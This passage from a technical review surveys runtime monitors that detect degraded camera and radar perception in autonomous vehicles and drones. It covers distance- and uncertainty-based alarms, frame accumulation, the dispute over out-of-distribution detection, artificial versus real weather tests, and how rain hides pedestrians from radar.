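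One new image has a brightness of 120 and a contrast of 50, and another has the same brightness but a contrast of 30. Both differ from the average by one standard deviation in each feature, so a distance that ignored the correlation would be the same for both. The formula gives $D^2 = 1.11$ for the first and $D^2 = 10$ for the second, or distances of 1.05 and 3.16. The second image is bright but has low contrast, as images of daylight fog tend to. If the features follow a normal distribution, 57% of the training images are farther from the average than the first image, and only 0.7% are farther than the second.

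Practical monitors use hundreds of features from inside a neural network. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) took these features from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad image collections. Their best monitor used a normalising flow instead of one average and one covariance matrix. A normalising flow is a network that learns how densely the training images fill each region of the feature space, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image falls in a sparse region. In dense synthetic fog, the best combination reached an AUROC of 1.00, rounded to two decimals. This score measures how well it distinguished foggy street scenes from clear ones. The test did not record whether a perception network made mistakes on those scenes.

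In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) propose using such a distance as a hard limit, beyond which the system must stop or hand over to a person. They demonstrate the idea on a toy computer-vision problem, where accuracy fell as the test images moved further from the training data. A limit for a real vehicle would have to be set using its own network and data from its own roads.

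### Ranges of neuron activation

A range monitor records what the network's neurons normally do. The version that Dario and colleagues built for runway detection works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the training images and collect the last-layer values for every box it draws.
2. Keep only the values that belong to correct detections.
3. Sort them into clusters of similar values.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron.
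5. During operation, raise an alarm if a new detection's values fall outside the stored ranges of every cluster.

The check is fast because it needs only simple comparisons, but its separate ranges ignore how values vary together. In the two-feature example, a brightness of 120 and a contrast of 30 are both ordinary values, so a monitor with a single cluster would accept the foggy image that the Mahalanobis distance flags. Smaller clusters reduce this problem. A more basic limitation is that the monitor cannot catch missed objects, because it has no values to check when the detector draws no box.

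Step 2 comes from an experiment by Guérin and colleagues. One of their classifiers mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and some of these had values unusual enough to stretch the ranges considerably. Leaving out images that a classifier mislabelled raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%. The gain was small but consistent across their tests, and it required no extra computation during operation.

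### Output uncertainty

A segmentation network assigns each pixel a probability for every category. Entropy, $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how uncertain the output looks. It is 0.14 if the probabilities are 0.98 for road and 0.02 for grass, and 1 if both are 0.5.

Keser and colleagues tested whether scores from a segmentation network trained on clear street scenes could distinguish images with dense synthetic fog from clear ones. The entropy of the network's output gave an AUROC of only 0.64, and energy, another output score, gave 0.49, which is no better than chance. A score computed from the network's gradients, which describe how its output would respond to small internal changes, reached 0.98. The network's internal state therefore differed strongly between foggy and clear images, even though its output probabilities barely did.

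Monte Carlo dropout takes more computation. It runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off. If the outputs vary widely, the prediction is uncertain. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, used this method for a drone that must find a landing spot away from roads and buildings. For each pixel and category, their monitor adds three standard deviations to the average probability to get a cautious estimate. If the average probability of "road" is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the cautious estimate is 0.34. With a limit of 0.3, the drone would reject the spot, although it would accept it based on the average alone.

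Repeated runs take time. The team's network needed about a minute for one full-resolution image, so it processes a reduced image first, and the monitor rechecks only small patches around the candidate spots. The team tested the system on drone images taken from about 50 metres, with artificial disturbances added, and found it much safer than opening a parachute wherever the drone happened to be. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) similarly uses output uncertainty to detect when a car's segmentation network has entered conditions that differ from its training.

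### A second network that predicts errors

Engineers can also train a second network to predict the perception network's errors. They run the perception network on labelled images, record where it was wrong, and train the second network on those records, using either the image or the perception network's internal values as input. Keser and Knoll's monitor for missed objects, described earlier, works this way.

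Klingner (2021), in *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, predicts segmentation quality from errors in depth estimation. The system also estimates depth from the camera image and compares it with lidar measurements, which provide a reference that the camera alone lacks. A large depth error suggests that the segmentation is poor too. In dense fog, however, the lidar may miss the same objects as the camera, which would be a common-cause failure.

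Aher trained a camera-health network without a record of errors, using clear driving images with artificial disturbances of known severity. The network's health score differed from the target by 0.064 on average. The target came from Aher's own formula, so this figure measures how well the network recovers the severities, not whether the formula weights them correctly for a given detector.

The lead varied widely around its average of 0.47 on the severity scale. In snow, the monitor raised its alarm 0.70 before the detector lost a fifth of its accuracy. The lead was 0.50 in fog, 0.30 in rain and only 0.10 in motion blur. The monitor also raised alarms for glare, sensor noise and three other disturbances, none of which ever reduced the detector's accuracy by a fifth. These were false alarms for this detector, and they make the long leads less impressive, because a monitor that reacts to any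 visible change will always be early.

*Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) presents an image quality safety model for agricultural machines, which have to detect obstacles through dust, dirt and rain. The model estimates from each image how likely the perception system is to work as intended, and classifies the image as unsafe if that likelihood is below a minimum and safe otherwise. Its accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 98.9% on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or overexposed.

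This corresponds to 18 to 38 errors. Accuracy does not distinguish misses from false alarms, and it depends on the mix of images. If one image in a hundred were unsafe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. The result is a good sign for conditions like the five tested, but an engineer would still need the miss rate for each of the five.

### Adding up scores over frames

A single high score may come from a passing reflection, whereas fog raises the score in frame after frame. A monitor can distinguish the two by accumulating evidence across frames, but it first needs a comparable score for each frame.

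*Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes how to calculate a p-value from reconstruction error. The p-value is the fraction of calibration images whose error is at least as large as the new image's, so 20 out of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.02. The autoencoder has a random element, so it can reconstruct the same image several times, and each reconstruction gets its own p-value. These p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a familiar image and cluster near 0 for an unfamiliar one.

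A martingale test detects this crowding by treating each p-value as a fair bet. One such bet multiplies the stake by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, which averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If the stake grows large, the image probably does not belong with the training data. The logarithm of the stake can serve as the frame's score, $M_t$.

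The monitor then adds up the scores:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + M_t - \delta)$$

Here $S_t$ is the running total after frame $t$, and $\delta$ is an allowance set slightly above the usual score in good conditions. While the scores stay below $\delta$, the total remains at zero. When the scores exceed $\delta$, the total grows until it reaches the alarm limit.

Suppose that a clear frame scores 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.4 and the alarm limit is 2. One frame with a bright reflection scores 1 and lifts the total to 0.6, and three clear frames bring it back to zero. The delay in lasting fog depends on how far the score exceeds the allowance, as this example shows for a car travelling at 20 metres per second with ten frames per second:

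| Condition | Score per frame | Change in total per frame | Delay before alarm | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 0.8 | +0.4 | 5 frames, 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Light fog | 0.5 | +0.1 | 20 frames, 2 s | 40 m |
| Haze | 0.35 | −0.05 | no alarm | – |

Accumulation is therefore slowest in light fog, which can already greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. In the stopped-car scenario described earlier, 1.4 seconds passed between the first missed detection and the crash. A two-second delay would be fatal if the fog and the car appeared together, but harmless if the fog had set in well before the car came into range. Lowering the limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and frequent false alarms create problems too.

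### The dispute over out-of-distribution input

Several of these methods measure how unfamiliar an image is. Guérin and colleagues consider this the wrong target because unfamiliar input does not necessarily cause an error. They would judge a monitor only by whether it catches the network's errors.

They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly when an image becomes unfamiliar to a classifier. When they brightened a set of small photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. At a factor of 2, the images clearly differ from the training data, yet the classifier is still right on four out of five. Whoever designs the test must decide which of these images count as out-of-distribution (OOD), and that decision affects how good the monitor appears.

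Choosing a monitor by how well it detects OOD images can also lead engineers to pick one that catches fewer errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of image sets and networks, scoring each monitor separately on finding OOD images and on finding errors. The range monitor caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage was not visible in the OOD scores. They also found that even a perfect OOD detector would miss errors. Together, these results are a strong reason not to treat OOD scores as proof of safety.

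The best reply comes from Dario and colleagues, in a later paper that Guérin co-wrote. They accept that errors are what matters but keep OOD monitoring as one of three complementary layers. The first layer checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the second whether the image resembles the training data, and the third whether the network's internal values or output show signs of an error. The first two can reject an image before the network has processed it. They treat unfamiliar images with caution because such images can cause failures. The network may handle them well, but good results on familiar test images are not evidence that it will.

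Unfamiliarity also gives some information about errors, as shown by the correlation with depth error that Goyal and colleagues found. Keser and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on German street scenes and tested them on Indian ones. When they kept only the most familiar quarter of the Indian images, one network's segmentation score, which measures how well its regions overlap with the correct ones, rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The gain was modest and required discarding three quarters of the images, which a car could not do while driving.

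Judging monitors by a detector's errors also requires choosing how misplaced a box must be to count as wrong, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Dario and colleagues count a runway box as wrong if its overlap with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover, is less than 0.7. At the more common limit of 0.5, some of these boxes would count as correct, and some justified alarms would count as false alarms.

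A network can also produce a correct estimate by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes rejecting an output when the internal features the network needs for its estimate are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. Under Guérin and colleagues' definition, this would be a false alarm whenever the estimate happened to be correct. But an aircraft on approach can hardly rely on an estimate made without those features.

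An engineer can use unfamiliarity as a warning sign, but the claimed miss rate has to refer to the perception network's errors.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin and several co-authors also introduced three measures that express a monitor's benefit and cost for the whole system. In their simplest form, each is a share of all images:

- **Safety gain:** the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
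- **Residual hazard:** the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm.
- **Availability cost:** the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose a detector makes errors on four of ten images, and the monitor raises an alarm on three of those four and on two of the six correct ones. Dividing each count by all ten images gives a safety gain of 0.3 (three errors caught), a residual hazard of 0.1 (one error missed) and an availability cost of 0.2 (two false alarms). Dario and colleagues instead divide the first two counts by the four images with errors and the third by the six correct ones, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.33. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same denominators.

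The measures can also account for how dangerous each error is. Suppose that three of the four errors are missed cars parked behind a barrier, and the fourth is a missed pedestrian on the road. If the monitor raises alarms for the cars but not for the pedestrian, and only dangerous errors count, the safety gain falls to 0, the residual hazard stays at 0.1 and the availability cost rises to 0.5, because all five alarms were unnecessary.

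#### The fuzzy monitor

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied these measures to a monitor whose rules people can read. The monitor describes each driving image by its weather, road type, time of day and properties such as brightness and contrast. It then sorts similar images into "fuzzy" groups, which an image can partly belong to, and gives each group a rule that predicts whether an object detector will miss something. From 6,127 images, the method learned ten groups. Two of them predicted unreliable detection, including one for very dark images of city streets on clear nights.

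The researchers tested it on images inside the ODD that they had derived from the reliable groups. They compared it with other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

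The fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of the detector's errors, while random alarms caught about half. The monitor's availability cost was low mainly because it raised an alarm on only 3% of the images. Just over half of its alarms were correct, compared with about 41% of random alarms, so its rules were somewhat better than chance at identifying errors. When the researchers counted only dangerous misses of a stopped car ahead, the monitor's safety gain was zero.

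The paper nevertheless concludes that the monitor can enhance safety, and attributes the low gain to limited room for improvement inside the ODD. The residual hazard contradicts this explanation, since the detector still missed something in about 40% of the images. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but the sums in the table range from 0.40 to 0.47. Small differences between the monitors therefore mean little. The rules may help engineers describe where a detector works, but the experiment does not support using them as an alarm.

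### Driving models that produce text

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measured how well a change in their driving model's written reason works as an alarm for unsafe scenes. The model, Alpamayo R1, plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a reason for it. Besides fog, they added noise and brightness changes to the recorded scenes. They counted any change in the reason's wording as an alarm, and they called a scene unsafe if the path shifted by more than 5 metres from the one planned with the original images.

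| Disturbance | Unsafe scenes | Unsafe scenes detected | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Dense fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |

The alarm worked best when the images were only slightly degraded. Under severe noise, it missed more than a third of the unsafe scenes and raised false alarms in more than a quarter of the others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when the image carries little information, the part of the model that writes text defaults to common phrases, so the stated reason remains fluent while the path drifts. In one typical failure, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" became an instruction to stay in lane, with the stated reason that nothing needed attention. The new instruction was worded with no more doubt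 than the one for the clear image.

The label "unsafe" may overstate the danger. The 5-metre limit appears to combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path, which would make the typical shift at the limit only about 0.6 metres per point. A shifted path is also not necessarily worse. In dense fog, nearly half the paths crossed the limit, but the average distance from the path the recorded car took grew only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres. The alarm therefore predicts that the model will change its plan, which does not mean the new plan will be wrong.

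A car in fog has no clear version of the scene for comparison, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the reasons from successive frames or training a small network to recognise unreliable reasons. Speed is another obstacle because the model took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre processor.

### Do results from artificial weather hold in real weather?

Guérin and colleagues note that most studies of how monitors detect changed conditions, such as weather or sensor faults, add artificial disturbances to test images. Researchers can then test the same scene with and without fog, at any severity. These disturbances vary in realism. Aher's fog thickens with distance, following the physics of real fog. Dario and colleagues used a common set of image disturbances that simulates fog by laying a cloudy texture over the whole picture, so nearby objects fade as much as distant ones.

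Keser and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, since they tested the same monitoring methods on artificial and real weather. They set each threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of clear images, then measured the share of bad-weather images that it also accepted. The table gives this share for four of the feature networks they tried, each combined with a normalising flow:

| Feature network | Dense artificial fog | Real fog | Artificial rain | Real rain |
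|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0% | 8% | 0% | 35% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 21% | 4% | 4% | 22% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 9% | 35% | 0% | 58% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 70% | 59% | 37% | 67% |

Rain was much harder to recognise in real images than in artificial ones. Two monitors caught every image with artificial rain, but one accepted 35% of the real rain images and the other 58%. The artificial rain consisted of visible drops on the lens, whereas the real images showed rain in the air and on the road. The measurements at Cardington showed that these affect a camera differently, so a monitor's results on one are weak evidence of its performance on the other.

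The errors went in both directions. The CLIP monitor accepted 21% of the images with dense artificial fog but only 4% of the images with real fog. The ranking of the four monitors also changed, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing one. The Grounding DINO monitor was the best in both kinds of artificial weather, while the CLIP monitor was the best in both kinds of real weather.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The researchers added artificial weather to one set of street scenes and took the real weather from another set, with different roads. For the real-weather test, they also included clear images from the second set in the monitor's training data. Some of the difference may therefore come from the cameras and places, and the strength of the real fog and rain is unknown. Even so, a developer who relied on the artificial images would have chosen the weaker monitor and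 underestimated its misses in rain.

Training on artificial weather worked better in Aher's experiment. The camera-health network was trained only on artificial disturbances, but it identified real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each type of weather) of 84.2%. The real images had no severity labels, so the experiment could not test whether the health score was correct or whether the alarm would have come before the detector failed.

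Researchers can use artificial weather to find out what a monitor is sensitive to and to compare the same scene at several severities. To estimate the monitor's miss rate on the road, they need images of real weather recorded with the camera the vehicle will carry.

### From single frames to a moving vehicle

Most of these experiments score images one at a time, so their results do not translate directly into warning time. For example, if fog forms over ten minutes and severity rises steadily from 0 to 1, Aher's lead of 0.50 in fog gives the car five minutes of warning. If the car instead enters a fog bank at 25 metres per second and reaches full severity within 100 metres, the same lead gives it two seconds, minus any delay from adding up scores.

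Single-frame miss rates are also a poor guide to how often a monitor will miss several bad frames in a row. Successive frames show almost the same scene through the same fog, so a monitor that misses one bad frame is likely to miss the next four as well. If misses were independent, a monitor that misses 20% of bad frames would miss five in a row only once in about 3,000 cases. Measuring how long these runs of misses last requires continuous recordings. Artificial noise that changes at random from frame to frame would make the runs look shorter than they are.

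Finally, experiments on recorded images cannot show how a vehicle's response to an alarm would change what happens next. A car that slowed down would reduce motion blur and gain time to detect a pedestrian, while one that braked sharply might be hit from behind. These experiments count the alarm as equally correct in both cases. Monitors that predict unsafe driving, and not just perception errors, therefore need tests in which the vehicle can respond to the alarm.

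## Experiments on radar data

Designers tend to treat radar as the sensor that still works when fog or rain has degraded the others. Possenti and colleagues mention a diagnosis method that uses radar only as a fault-free reference for checking the camera and lidar, and they found comparatively little research on faults in radar itself. Radar works well in most weather, but rain can hide a weak echo, such as a pedestrian's, without leaving any trace in the data that the perception network receives. Few researchers have tried to build a monitor for this.

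### From chirps to a map of distance and speed

A frequency-modulated radar transmits chirps, which are short signals whose frequency rises steadily. An echo arrives slightly late, so its frequency is lower than the one the radar is transmitting at that moment. The receiver measures the difference, called the beat frequency:

$$f_b = \frac{2Br}{cT}$$

Here $r$ is the distance to the object, $c$ is the speed of light, and $B$ is the rise in frequency over a chirp of length $T$. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) tested a radar in artificial rain. The radar sweeps 1.5 GHz in 51.2 microseconds, so an object 20 metres away gives a beat frequency of 3.9 MHz. A Fourier transform splits the signal from each chirp into its frequencies, which gives the echo strength at each distance.

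This radar measures speed by comparing successive chirps, which it sends every 60 microseconds. In that time, a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.09 millimetres. This is far too little to change the measured distance, but it shifts the phase of the returning wave by about 17 degrees. A second Fourier transform, across the chirps, converts these phase shifts into speeds. The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid in which each cell holds the echo strength at one distance and one speed. Small differences between the signals at the receiving antennas then give the direction.

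### A threshold that follows the noise

Every cell contains some noise, so the radar needs a rule for deciding which cells hold real echoes. The usual rule is called CFAR, for "constant false alarm rate". *Probabilistic Denoising-Enhanced ISAC for Stochastic Cluttered Mobile Environments* (2026) describes the common version. For each cell, the software skips the immediate neighbours, called guard cells, because a strong echo spills into them. It averages the power in a ring of training cells further out and multiplies the average by a fixed factor to get a threshold. The cell counts as a detection if its power exceeds that threshold.

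The factor depends on how the noise behaves. *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022), a thesis, examined a nearly empty patch of radar data over 1,050 frames and found that the noise power follows an exponential distribution. For such noise, with $N$ training cells and a permitted false detection probability $P$ per cell, the factor is

$$\alpha = N\left(P^{-1/N} - 1\right)$$

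With 50 training cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million per cell, $\alpha$ is 15.9, so an echo must be about 12 decibels stronger than the local noise to be detected. There would then be about one false detection in every fifteen maps of 256 by 256 cells.

If the noise in every cell becomes ten times as strong, the threshold also becomes ten times as high, so the number of false detections stays the same but the radar stops reporting its weakest echoes. The output looks as clean as before, which helps a tracker but makes the degradation harder to detect for a monitor that receives only this output.

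Some perception networks receive only the points that pass this threshold. Others use the map itself, because thresholding discards information. A third option is to keep a fixed percentage of the strongest cells. *4DR P2T* (2025) reports that the first detector for the K-Radar dataset used this method, while a later version used CFAR points. Fixing the percentage also fixes the number of points, so that number gives no information about the weather.

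A monitor's access to the signal matters just as much. *Anomaly Detection in Radar Data Using PointNets* (Griebel, Authaler and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a popular commercial radar that outputs finished points and hides its signal processing. Buyers of such a sensor can get its noise floor, the general level of noise in the map, only if the manufacturer provides it.

### How rain hides a pedestrian

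The most useful measurements of rain noise are twenty years old. Hassen (2006), in *Indicators for the Signal Degradation and Optimization of Automotive Radar Sensors*, aimed a Bosch prototype at a metal reflector 50 metres away on an airfield and recorded the signal-to-noise ratio during a summer storm. The ratio fell by about 10 decibels at 10 mm/h of rain and by 16 at 90 mm/h. Hassen fitted this formula to the share $S$ of the dry ratio that remained at rain rate $I$:

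$$S = 0.38\, I^{-0.42}\, e^{-0.014 I}$$

Hassen attributes the first part, $0.38\,I^{-0.42}$, to the higher noise floor and the exponential to the weaker echo. At 25 mm/h, the noise floor rises by 10 decibels and the echo loses 1.5. Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 metres away and has an echo 20 decibels above the noise floor in dry weather. Applying Hassen's changes gives these values, all relative to the dry noise floor:

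| | Dry | Rain, 25 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 0 dB | 10 dB |
| Detection threshold | 12 dB | 22 dB |
| Pedestrian's echo | 20 dB | 18.5 dB |
| Echo minus threshold | +8 dB | −3.5 dB |

The pedestrian disappears from the radar's output. Attenuation alone would not have caused this, since an echo of 18.5 decibels is well above the dry threshold. Because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, the radar could detect the pedestrian up to about 63 metres away in dry weather and 33 metres in the rain, if the other values stayed the same. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would therefore have two seconds less to respond.

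The example may not fully apply to a current radar. The echo loss is plausible, because the Cardington measurements imply about 1 decibel over the same distance. The rise in noise is less certain, because it is based on one storm, one radar and a curve fitted to the total loss. Sezgin and colleagues' newer radar showed the rain mainly as extra detections close to the sensor, out to about 5 metres at 16 mm/h and 11 metres at 98 mm/h. A radar that separates distances and speeds this finely probably keeps much of the rain noise separate from the echo of a pedestrian at 40 metres.

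In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres, in rain of up to 98 mm/h and in fog with visibility down to 6 metres. After correcting a constant offset in their radar model, they needed no weather adjustment beyond the standard attenuation formulas. In the heaviest rain, the radar returned more points than expected around the dummy at distances up to 15 metres, because some came from the rain. A monitor that treated a high point count as a sign of good data would have overrated the data in those cases.

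### Rain, interference and a covered sensor

Other problems can also raise the noise floor or weaken echoes. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) lists three sources of radar interference: the sensor itself, other radars on the same car, and radars on other cars. Water, mud or snow on the cover is a separate problem, and the three call for different responses. Slowing down helps in rain, changing frequency may help against interference, and a dirty cover needs cleaning. Their usual signatures differ enough for a monitor to attempt a diagnosis:

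| Cause | Noise and clutter | Echoes from objects | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the air | More, especially near the sensor | Somewhat weaker, more so with distance | Minutes to hours |
| Other radars | More, often across the whole map | Same strength, but possibly buried | Comes and goes with traffic |
| Covered sensor | Unchanged, or less as road echoes fade | Weaker at all distances | Until the cover is clean or dry |

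Rain often brings two of these at once, since it also wets the cover. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), water on the cover can bend the beam, while a layer of ice has no effect. Snow would then be a problem mainly when it melts.

### Measuring the noise directly

Hassen's rain indicator measures the power reflected from 5 to 15 metres in front of the car. At that distance, rain gives a strong return and attenuation is negligible. The method compares the radar's four beams to avoid mistaking a lorry for rain, since a vehicle usually appears in one or two beams while rain fills all four. In the storm, the four readings stayed within 3 decibels of each other.

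The indicator then converts the near-range return into an estimated loss of signal-to-noise ratio for distant objects. In the example above, it would estimate a loss of 11.5 decibels. The pedestrian's echo was only 8 decibels above the detection threshold, so the monitor should raise an alarm. The estimated loss is a better basis for an alarm than the rain rate because it relates directly to what the radar can still detect. However, Hassen derived the conversion from the same storm that provided the test data. The returns were also 5 to 10 decibels stronger than in earlier studies, perhaps because drops splashed up from the ground.

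A second indicator, the operating point of the receiver's mixer diode, detects water on the cover. A wet surface reflects some of the transmitted power straight back into the receiver, which shifts this operating point. The reading doesn't depend on objects in front of the car, so it also works on an empty road. When Hassen sprayed water on the antenna lens, the radar detected fewer than five objects, down from more than ten.

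Sezgin and colleagues built a more complete monitor that uses the spread of measured speeds, the density of points, the raw signal strength and the size of the cluster of echoes nearest the sensor. Fuzzy rules, like those of the camera monitor described earlier, combine these into a rating of good, moderate or poor for every 2 metres of distance. The monitor also marks which distances and speeds the rain has contaminated, so a tracker could ignore points there and use the rest.

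The team trained the ratings on the number of radar points from an approaching car within 20 metres of the sensors. They tested the monitor on new recordings but published only examples, without miss or false alarm rates. Their radar detected the car with plenty of points in every test drive, even in heavy rain, so the recordings contained few failures, if any, for the monitor to detect. A pedestrian at 40 metres would have been a harder test.

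### Blockage and missing echoes

A blockage monitor can check for echoes from stationary objects common along roads, such as guard rails, signs and parked cars. If a radar stops receiving them while the car is moving, it is probably covered. This check is less reliable on an empty road, where a clean radar also receives few echoes. *Millimeter Wave Radar Occlusion Detection Based on Spectral Estimation* (Wang, Long and Gong) proposes using the background instead. The method removes detected objects from the map with CFAR and tracks the distribution of the remaining power over time. The patent *EP 3914924 B1* covers a learned classifier that labels the sensor as blocked, partially blocked or unblocked.

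*Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, shows how such diagnostics perform in three production cars. The researchers covered the cars' front radars with panels that imitated road grime, poor repairs and spruce needles, but left the cameras clear. They then drove each car at 25 miles per hour towards a soft dummy vehicle.

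| | Panels with which warning and braking failed | Self-diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 6 of 14 | In a repeat test, reported an error after about 15 minutes |
| Vehicle 2 | 0 of 15 | Never reported an error |
| Vehicle 3 | 0 of 15 | Reported errors although braking still worked |

At that speed, Vehicle 1 would have travelled about 10 kilometres before warning its driver that emergency braking was unavailable. A long delay makes sense for a diagnostic that must not react to every empty road, but the warning comes too late to be useful.

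Vehicle 3's warning is harder to judge, because it was a false alarm if the monitor is meant to report failed braking but possibly correct if it is meant to report a degraded radar. All three cars combined radar and camera, and the clear camera may have compensated for the covered radar. In fog, the camera could not do this, and Vehicle 2's lack of a warning might then be a miss. The panels were dry and fixed in place, so the tests did not reproduce a film of water that builds up and runs off.

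### False points and short-lived tracks

A monitor that receives only processed radar points can look for points that match no real object, but radar produces many of these even in good weather. Griebel and colleagues labelled three and a half minutes of city driving and found that about 2% of the points were moving "ghosts", caused by reflections off several surfaces or by errors in the estimated direction. About three quarters of all measurements contained at least one ghost, so a single ghost is not evidence of bad weather. Their network learned to flag individual ghost points, which helps a tracker, but the experiment did not involve rain.

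Short-lived tracks are a more promising sign of degraded data. Suppose a tracker drops an object after three consecutive misses. If the radar detects a pedestrian in 90% of frames, the probability of missing the pedestrian in three given consecutive frames is 0.1%. If rain lowers the detection rate to 50%, that probability rises to 12.5%, and the pedestrian's track will repeatedly break off and restart. A monitor could count these breaks among objects that should still be in view. It would need to allow for junctions and dense traffic, where objects often pass behind one another. It would also miss a pedestrian whose echo never crossed the detection threshold, because the tracker would never have started a track.

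### Reconstruction error and OOD scores

Reconstruction error, described earlier for camera images, also works on range-Doppler maps. In *MCROOD*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) trained a reconstruction-based monitor on people sitting, standing and walking in front of a short-range 60 GHz radar. The monitor had to classify any other moving object as out-of-distribution (OOD). The AUROC was 0.97 for sitting, 0.92 for standing and 0.97 for walking. These results are good, but the task has little to do with weather.

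This method might detect rain in radar maps better than fog in camera images, because rain adds random noise, which an autoencoder cannot compress. The reconstruction error should therefore rise with the noise floor. However, many systems scale each map to a standard range before passing it to the network, which could remove most of this increase in error.

The closest evidence on OOD scores inside a radar network comes from studies of confidence. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) trained ten networks to sort radar echoes into seven classes, including cars, pedestrians and stop signs. They used 192,186 samples for training and tested the networks on 22,954 samples from the same scene and 33,895 from a new one. They also tested the networks on artificially corrupted signals and on five kinds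 of object absent from the training data, such as sandbags.

The networks were overconfident even when wrong, and their confidence became less reliable as the corruption increased. Recalibration, which adjusts the confidence scores after training, helped considerably, but the networks remained overconfident in the new scene. The simplest form lowers all scores together, which brings them closer to the networks' actual accuracy but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, as a monitor needs to do.

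A follow-up, *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), addresses weak echoes, which rain can cause. Weaker echoes carry less information about the type of object that produced them, so the paper trains the network with less certain labels for ambiguous echoes. This could make the network's confidence fall as rain weakens the signal, but the paper tested the method with artificial noise, not rain.

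### What the weather datasets test

*K-Radar* (2022) is a dataset of 35,000 radar frames from 58 drives in conditions including fog, rain, sleet and heavy snow. It stores the full radar signal by distance, direction, height and speed, so researchers can measure the noise floor before any threshold removes it. In the paper's comparison, a radar detector was more robust in bad weather than a similar lidar detector. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) also lists RADIATE, a 2021 radar dataset recorded for perception in bad weather.

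These datasets were built to test detectors, so using them to test a monitor takes some care. K-Radar's labels record the weather but not whether it degraded the radar data. Radar handles fog well, so nearly all the alarms from a monitor trained to recognise fog would be false. The number of frames is also misleading, because they come from only 58 drives. That is about eight drives on average for each of the seven weather classes, so a monitor might learn to recognise particular roads. A sounder test would run a radar detector on whole drives excluded from the monitor's training, record the detector's errors and count how many the monitor flagged.

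Simulated data does not fill the gap. Like *FogDrive*, *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds bad weather only to its camera and lidar data, partly because no validated model of radar degradation exists. This choice is defensible for comparing detectors, but the dataset cannot be used to test a radar monitor.

Other researchers have had little reason to study how weather degrades radar. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) found that spray from a car ahead degraded the cameras and most of the lidars, while the radar tracked the car throughout. The paper left the radar out of its quantitative analysis. But a car's large metal rear is an easy target for radar, and a pedestrian or cyclist in the same spray might not be.

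Most published work on radar in bad weather measures how robust detection is. The studies by Hassen and by Sezgin and colleagues come closest to testing a weather monitor, but neither gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate. *A noise analysis of 4D RADAR* offers a related metric for how much rain of different intensities changes the radar's output, but a change in output is not necessarily an error. Engineers who need to know how often a radar monitor misses rain-related failures will have to measure it themselves.

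### Radar on drones

There is even less evidence for drones. The one airborne example in Possenti and colleagues' review of radar faults modelled weak amplifiers and failed antenna elements, not weather. The physics does show how the problem differs for drones.

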